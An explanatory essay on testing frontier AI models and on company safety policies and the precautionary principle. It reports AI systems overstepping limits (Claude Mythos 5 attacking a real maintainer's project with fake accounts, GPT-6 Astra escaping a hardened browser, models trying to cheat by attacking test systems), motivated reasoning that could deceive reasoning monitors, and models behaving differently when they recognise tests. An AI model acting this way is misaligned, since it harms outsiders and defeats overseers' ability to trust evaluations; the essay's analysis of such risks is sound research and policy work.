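A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The best recent evidence on this comes from an AISI test that went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to extracts from its technical report published by the software developer Simon Willison. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

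Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas" that were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own study of the incident, examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then continued from that point in a simulation that couldn't reach the outside world. Separately, the researchers asked it whether an attack would harm anyone and whether the rules allowed it.

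After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also inserted a section instructing it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models they compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that doing so would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

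Mythos 5 probably understood the limits of its task, but that didn't prevent the attack. This is a serious problem for any test that consists of asking a model which actions would be wrong. A tester who had only asked such questions would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood those limits.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments. They listed 15 kinds of bad reasoning, such as inferring that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers use that tool. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated and the attack could therefore continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever reasoning led to finished tasks, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to test this. If they are right, a monitor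 that checks a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent may find only a sincere-looking explanation of why the model's actions are acceptable.

They then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

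Those two clean records are weaker evidence than they look. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, so the rule of three puts its rate below 1%. But those runs covered 100 scenarios three times each, and if the model does much the same thing each time it runs a given scenario, there were only about 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. GPT-5.5 had 500 runs, but when it held back, the main reason in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, so it might well attack if the attack were easier.

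Opus 5.5 may also have recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The newer Claude models, which attacked much less, mentioned this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at noticing when they are being tested.

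Recognising a simulation could also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently had it believed they were real. The researchers nonetheless advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. They cite a case in July when Mythos 5 wrongly wrote that its targets were simulated, and an OpenAI finding that models showed the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. However, their own evidence comes only from hacking challenges and relies heavily on written reasoning that nobody can fully verify.

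### Harder measurements and older results

Models' abilities are getting harder to measure, even without deliberate underperformance on tests. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

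To measure a horizon of 27 hours, testers need tasks that take skilled people days, and ideally they pay several people to do each one. At the start of the year, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. There were also fewer and fewer tasks that models failed. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, estimated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No one could have confidently applied a rule requiring extra safeguards at 24 hours to that model, because 24 hours falls well inside the interval.

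The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

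It is also unclear how well these scores predict performance on work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of how much of a researcher's job a model can do. The gap is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually check whether a break-in has worked.

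Evidence about models also goes out of date quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, then over six months they grow by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2,

so a result that is six months old describes a model with about a third of the current horizon. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, which is quick for a study of this size. By then most of its models were about eight months old or more. If horizons had kept doubling at the same rate after the trial ended, they would have grown nearly twentyfold by December 2026. This doesn't mean that models had become 20 times as helpful to novices in a laboratory, since METR's tasks are mostly software. But nobody should assume that the help had stayed the same.

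How long a test result stays useful depends on what it shows. If testers show that a model can do something dangerous, its successors can probably do it too, but a finding that it can't may last only until the next release. Results about a model's tendencies are a poor guide to the next version because tendencies can change in either direction. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%.

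### What to infer from an inconclusive test

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows roughly how far an inconclusive result should change someone's mind. Imagine a person who thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double a novice's odds of success or to make no difference. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting the doubling would miss it 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would find nothing about 95% of the time. After a result of "no significant difference", the person should therefore put the probability of a doubling at

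0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%,

down from 50%. The result is evidence against the danger, but not much. It counts for more against a larger effect. The researchers give their trial a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and the same calculation would lower the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%.

Someone who takes the precautionary approach would conclude from a result like this that the developer has not yet shown that the model is safe, so the safeguards should stay. Critics object that almost no feasible trial could show this, so the developer would face restrictions almost regardless of the result. The precautionary reading also leaves out the trial's finding that a very large effect was unlikely with those models. Its defenders can answer that for a harm as severe as a pandemic, a fall from 50% to 40% is far too small to justify relaxing the safeguards.

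When testers look for a serious effect and don't find one, someone who takes the evidence-led approach concludes that heavy restrictions lack support for now. The objection is that a weak test would probably give the same result even if the danger were real. This would give a developer that wants to release a model a reason to run a small trial, which is less likely to find anything. An evidence-led regulator can address that by setting the size of the trial in advance and giving little weight to any trial that could not have detected the effect. Delay is harder to address, because a trial large enough to settle the matter might take a year, and by then people would be using a different model.

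## Company promises to act when a model becomes dangerous

In a threshold commitment, or if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability. This settles part of the argument early, because the company decides how it will respond to a test result before it has one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea, gives it roughly this form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model until they are.

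The idea appeals to both camps. The company chooses its safeguard before anyone is harmed and before an approaching launch date makes delay harder, as the precautionary camp wants. It also satisfies the evidence-led camp, because no restriction applies until there is evidence about an actual model. Someone who expects models to help build weapons next year and someone who thinks they never will can agree to the same promise, because the second person expects that its restrictions will never apply.

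A usable promise specifies five things: a threat, such as a novice making a known pathogen; a capability threshold for that threat; a test for whether a model has reached it; a safeguard to apply if it has; and a person or body with the authority to decide. A company with a threshold but no good test won't know when it has to act. If it has both but hasn't chosen a safeguard, it will have to devise one while its competitors are releasing models.

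The promise also has to cover unclear results, which are common. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was consistent both with AI being no help to novices and with AI more than doubling their success. After a result like that, a company that had promised to act only once it had shown that a model was over the threshold would not have to do anything. It would have to apply the full safeguard if it had instead promised to act unless it could show that the model was under the threshold. One company can therefore be far more precautionary than another even if they publish identical thresholds and safeguards.

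### The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies

Companies also differ in whether they promise to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies. All 12 cover accountability, but only 8 give conditions for halting development plans.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the newest policy among the leading developers, with version 3.4 taking effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

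| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Misuse (including weapons and cyberattack), automated AI research, misaligned models |
| Thresholds | Two for weapons, one for each other threat | High and Critical | Tracked levels, then critical levels |
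| Tests | No fixed list; a risk report every three to six months sets out the evidence | Automated benchmarks and expert assessments | Early-warning evaluations, then a wider assessment |
| Safeguards | The company's own plan, plus stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry | At High, before release; at Critical, during development as well | Mitigations that grow with the level, and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
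| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

The companies' promises differ most in their coverage of cyberattacks. OpenAI has a cyberattack threshold and delayed a model because of it. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, even though its models entered outside organisations' systems in 2026.

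Google DeepMind added tracked levels in April 2026. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to protect models against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. An earlier trigger makes an unclear test result less dangerous because the company doesn't have to move from ordinary safeguards to the strictest ones in a single decision.

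Each of the three companies makes the final decision about a model it wants to sell. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work, but OpenAI says the team remains.

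California and the EU now require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind, but the companies still set their own thresholds and can include exceptions to their commitments. For example, when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

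The first important test of a threshold commitment came when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the third level, ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical or biological weapon.

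Since October 2024, the policy had also required Anthropic to make the case that each new model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic could not do this for Opus 4. When it announced the decision on 22 May 2025, it wrote that it had not determined whether the model was over the threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

Part of the evidence was a small trial, described in Opus 4's system card, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The assisted group did about 2.5 times as well, but the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 if both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions. Drafting a good plan is also much easier than acquiring a weapon. Anthropic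 (2026) later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are separate models that scan what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, exempted vetted researchers from them, and tightened security against theft of the model.

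Eight days before the release, the company had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said the threat was large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the classifiers than through an employee stealing the weights. That may well be right, but relaxing the standard so soon before having to meet it gives outsiders grounds to suspect that the company fitted the standard to what it could already do.

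Anthropic has since described the cost of these safeguards to the company as reasonable. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that an earlier prototype of the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The classifiers can also inconvenience biologists by mistakenly blocking legitimate questions.

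The decision was precautionary because Anthropic accepted these costs without having shown that the danger was real. It was a mild kind of precaution, though, since people still got the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings $1 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. By the same calculation as in the pathogen example, withholding the model is worth it only if the probability of a catastrophe is above 1 in 100. Now suppose that safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent 80% of such catastrophes. They are worth it if the probability is above

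$20 million / (0.8 × $100 billion) = 0.025%,

or 1 in 4,000. If the probability is between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100, even an adviser who dislikes precaution should want the safeguards and oppose a ban. Threshold commitments work best in this range, where a fairly cheap safeguard removes most of the risk.

### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI faced a similar decision over Astra, and in that case the evidence became clear. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Like Anthropic, it acted because of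 the doubt. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was over the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

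OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The commitment delayed a valuable product and required monitoring, which the company estimated used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 in 12 requests still got past this layer, and other safeguards had to catch them. The company also gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Yet in AISI's simulated challenges, Astra attacked outsiders far more often than Sol did. Both results can be right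 because the tests measured different things, but a company that chooses its own tests can unintentionally choose ones that its model passes.

### The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and removed its promise to hold back even if other developers did not. Anthropic says the old policy required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these industry recommendations "unilaterally".

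Several new obligations replaced the promise. In its risk reports, Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk from its models after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says it will grade itself on but does not consider hard commitments. By April it had met two of these goals, one of which was to launch several ambitious security research projects.

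Outside experts must review a risk report in full if it covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information a reader needs to judge it. The trust can also ask for a review at other times. The reviewers publish their opinion but can't block a release.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold. First, it will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic wrote the new policy to prepare for.

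Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

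These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful company stops, careless ones keep going, take its customers and set the pace, and the world may end up in more danger. That depends on how much more risk the rivals add as a result. Suppose a careful company adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals together add 3. Stopping raises the total only if the rivals' contribution grows by more than 0.5 points, or about a sixth. That could happen, for instance if the careful company's research was making everyone's models safer. Anthropic argues that it could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is, which makes the argument much weaker.

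Karnofsky made a version of this case well before the rewrite. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, but was less sure a partial pause would do any good. He has since joined Anthropic, whose president he is married to, and defended the new policy. His earlier essay makes it hard to dismiss his view as one he adopted for his employer, although he already had the family connection when he wrote it.

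Another argument against automatic stopping is that a company that has to stop at a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). If stopping is no longer automatic, staff can report a high risk without shutting down their own company, so their reports may be more candid. But readers then have less assurance that anyone will act on those reports.

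Critics reply that a promise dropped under pressure gives no assurance, because a promise matters mainly when keeping it goes against the company's interests. Anthropic dropped this one when keeping it began to look that way, so they argue that outsiders should expect it to treat the replacements the same way. The record since February gives them some support. By July the company had revised its definition of the automated research threshold twice and its threshold for new biological weapons once. It published all three changes but described only the first, in April, as mostly a clarification.

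Anthropic's defenders can answer that it changed the policy openly, through its stated procedure, and before any model had required it to decide whether to pause. They can add that it suspended some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after it had dropped the promise. This shows that the company will sometimes make such a short pause without having promised to. But the old promise was meant for a much harder case, an open-ended pause while competitors caught up, and nobody has seen how Anthropic would act in that situation.

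The dispute became very public on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures are good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but weak evidence about whether the old policy would have made anyone safer, since people with such different views can't all have wanted the company to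 pause.

If competition makes a promise too hard for one company to keep alone, a shared promise might survive. Twelve days after the statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company wants AI developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability. Such an agreement would be a threshold commitment for the whole industry. It would answer Anthropic's main reason for giving up its own commitment, but only if the companies could check on one another.

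### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic's lower threshold for biology concerns known weapons, and its higher threshold concerns new ones. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon at least as harmful as Covid-19. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The company already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower one.

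No experiment can test the higher threshold directly, because nobody can ask a team to build a new pandemic weapon with a model's help and see whether it works. Testers instead use safer tasks that resemble parts of the job, then ask experts how much the results mean. The judgement about Mythos 5.2 may be right, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in detail, agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But he doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

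His doubt seems reasonable given the history of Anthropic's policy. The first version relied on a safety margin measured in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic was to test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to show that the model would stay under the threshold until effective compute had grown sixfold, so that the next test would come in time. But if a model crossed the threshold after only a threefold increase, it would do so between tests, and the company would learn of it afterwards.

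Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. It admitted at the same time that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that margin. The current policy has no numerical margin, so Anthropic has to judge how close a model is to the threshold without a reliable way to predict how much closer the next one will be.

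If a model crossed the higher threshold unnoticed, existing safeguards would still offer some protection. Anthropic plans to respond to a crossing by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and advising policymakers on how to detect the threat, but it doesn't promise to hold the model back. Its recommendations for the industry at that level are much stricter and call for protection that even a well-funded attacker would be unlikely to defeat. If Mythos 5.2 or its successor crossed the threshold unnoticed, the most worrying gap would be the one between Anthropic's plan and its industry recommendations, which would remain even if testing were perfect.

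### MIRI's objection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, objects to the whole approach. It argues that a developer that publishes a threshold and a matching safeguard implies, with a confidence nobody is entitled to, that it can tell when a model is becoming dangerous and knows what would make it safe. Neither may be true if the model can recognise tests and is better than its overseers at many kinds of work. MIRI therefore considers such frameworks harmful, because they make continued development look controlled when it is closer to a gamble.

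Anthropic's own documents support part of this. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined for more than two years, then gave up listing the required safeguards in advance. It also warns that once models can automate AI research, much of the evidence about their safety may be suspect because the models could have manipulated it.

The best reply is that a framework doesn't have to depend on this knowledge. It can require a developer to make a strong argument that a model is safe, and to stop if it can't. If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to make such an argument for a very capable model, developers following the framework would have to stop, even if not everyone agreed with MIRI. Companies are also going to build these models with or without frameworks, and a published threshold at least gives employees, journalists and regulators something specific to hold them to.

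This reply works only if the developer stops when it can't make the argument. Anthropic's industry recommendations have the right form, since they ask every frontier developer for a strong argument at each threshold. But since February 2026 the company has not committed to meeting them if other developers don't, and OpenAI has said it would consider an exception if a rival moves first. MIRI's objection is therefore harder to answer for companies' current policies than for the one Anthropic gave up.

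## The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle emerged in West Germany in the 1970s as a response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. One version requires a developer to stop unless it can show that its product is safe. The principle's supporters wanted to avoid repeating mistakes such as asbestos, which people kept using because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. In such cases, proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than 20 definitions of the principle, some far stricter than others.

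### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this form of the principle, called weak precaution, a government can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much. Principle 15 also does not assign the burden of proof.

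In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists meeting in Wisconsin agreed on a stronger version of the principle. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Unlike the Rio text, it doesn't mention cost or require the harm to be serious.

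Kaivanto also describes a "super-strong" form, under which an activity must stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this requires 100% certainty. No AI developer could meet that standard by testing, because even 3 million runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below one in a million.

### Three parts that change the rule

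Most versions have the same structure. A harm condition describes how bad the threat must be, a knowledge condition describes how much evidence there must be for it, and a prescribed response describes what people then have to do. For example:

*If a model could help someone cause mass deaths, and tests can't rule this out, its developer must add strong safeguards before release.*

This is close to the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. If the harm condition were "any injury" instead of mass deaths, the rule would cover almost every chatbot, since any of them might give bad medical advice. If the knowledge condition were "tests have shown that it does", Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards. If the response were "withhold the model", Anthropic would have kept Opus 4 from everyone on the same inconclusive evidence. Saying that one supports the precautionary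 principle for AI therefore means very little without specifying all three parts.

The parts also depend on one another, since it makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the threat is worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises the economist Alan Randall's further view that a measure should require less evidence if it is likely to produce more evidence. By that reasoning, a rule that makes developers monitor and report what their models do requires less evidence than a ban.

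Some companies already include conditions like these in their policies. Stelling and colleagues quote one developer's framework that counts an outcome only if it would be catastrophic, its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and the company can identify a causal pathway to it and simulate at least one threat scenario along that pathway. The last requirement is a demanding knowledge condition that excludes fanciful scenarios, but also any real danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate.

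### The argument for precaution

The argument for acting before there is proof has five premises:

1. An activity could cause harm that nobody could undo.
2. There are credible reasons to take this possibility seriously, even though nobody can reliably say how likely it is.
3. Proof may not arrive until the harm has happened.
4. Restricting the activity in the meantime would cost much less than the harm, and people could later recover most of what they lost.
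5. When people must risk one of two mistakes and can't tell which is more likely, they should risk the one they can recover from.

It follows that they should restrict the activity now.

Past cases support the third premise. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed them and found that governments tended to respond too late to emerging threats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also looked at cases that critics had called excessive precaution, and found that governments had often not regulated at all or had taken only mild steps, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin. He attributes the pattern to politics, since an influential group stands to lose money now while the harm is uncertain or far away. This is good evidence of a bias towards delay, but it probably overstates the bias, because the victims of a dangerous chemical eventually appear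 in hospital records and nobody keeps a list of medicines that a rule prevented.

Economists have an argument for something like the fifth premise that doesn't require anyone to be especially afraid of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Publishing its weights brings $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and does $30 billion of harm if it isn't. On average, publishing now is worth

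0.9 × $10 billion − 0.1 × $30 billion = $6 billion.

Now suppose that a year's testing would settle the question, and that the delay would cost $1 billion of the benefits. The company would then publish only a safe model, which is worth

0.9 × $9 billion = $8.1 billion.

Waiting is better by $2.1 billion, even though publishing now looked worthwhile. The difference, which economists call option value, comes from preserving a choice that publication would eliminate. If the company learned nothing from the year of testing and published anyway, it would end up with $5.1 billion, less than if it had published immediately. So the argument for waiting is strong when a decision is irreversible and useful evidence is expected, and much weaker otherwise.

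The fourth premise is the hardest to defend for AI. If a model would have sped up the search for a cancer drug, some patients will die during the delay and can't benefit from the drug later.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. Applied consistently, it ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

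Suppose a model might speed up both drug discovery and weapons work. If its developer releases it without limits, someone might use it to make a pathogen, so the strong form of the principle forbids unrestricted release. If the developer withholds it, people may die of diseases it would have helped to treat, and the next natural pandemic may arrive before a vaccine does, so the strong form forbids withholding it too. Releasing the model with biology questions blocked carries some of both risks, because the filter will miss some misuse and block some honest researchers.

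People often fail to notice that precaution can justify releasing an AI model as well as withholding it, because they are thinking about only one of the dangers. Someone who has just read about engineered viruses finds it obvious that precaution means withholding the model, while a cancer researcher might find it just as obvious that precaution means releasing it.

Applying the principle only to threats above some minimum level of evidence doesn't solve the problem, as Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, because the harm from a restriction may also be above that level. The evidence that restrictions would slow drug development is at least as strong as the evidence for most weapons scenarios. The threat and the harm from a restriction are rarely equal, so a sensible version of the principle would compare them. But this gives up the strong form, which doesn't allow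 for a comparison.

Sunstein also thinks the weak form is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But some people in the AI debate argue that governments should set catastrophic risks aside because they are so uncertain. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) responds to one such argument. The weak form rules out these arguments when they rest on uncertainty alone, so it has some content, but it doesn't settle what to do about the drug-and-weapons model.

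### Gardiner and the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution as a rule for special circumstances. The rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes his example, in which option A results in either getting $100 or being shot, and option B results in getting either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should take B.

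Maximin is a terrible rule for everyday life. Nobody would ever cross a road to visit a friend, because the worst outcome of crossing is death and the worst outcome of staying at home is a dull afternoon. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
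- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threat is realistic.

This concedes a lot to Sunstein. If there are good probabilities or large benefits at stake, Gardiner's version has nothing to say.

For some AI risks, there is no good basis for assigning probabilities. Sunstein asks how anyone could choose between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that people can often give a range such as "above 1% but below 5%". For a catastrophe, a range like that may be enough to make a decision. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefits, even a 1% chance of it makes the expected harm ten times the benefits.

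Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology to which maximin should apply, and also cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equivalent. These arguments don't fit together well. Someone who trusts the 10% figure doesn't need maximin, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify strong precautions. Maximin can be used if the figure is seen as a guess, but then the survey shows only that many experts take the threat seriously.

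Gardiner's rule requires that people care little about the gains they give up, which depends on the precaution. A ban on frontier models would fail this condition badly, since Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". The filters on Claude Opus 4 come much closer to meeting it, because they made the model somewhat more expensive to run and left nearly all of its uses intact. The rule therefore supports safeguards like these against severe misuse much more clearly than it supports withholding models.

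The cautious option also has to avoid the disaster. If one company withholds a model and a rival releases a similar one, the worst case is still possible, so the rule suits measures that cover every developer better than it suits restraint by one company. The disaster must also be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who studies this requirement, writes that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". After the summer of 2026, it is hard to call a model breaking into outside systems fanciful. The claim that a model could permanently escape human control is much larger, and people still disagree about whether it is realistic.

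Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that almost any rule would give the same advice. The objection has some merit, but the conditions still help identify where people disagree. Two people who argue about "precaution" may agree about the danger and disagree only about how much would be lost under a restriction.

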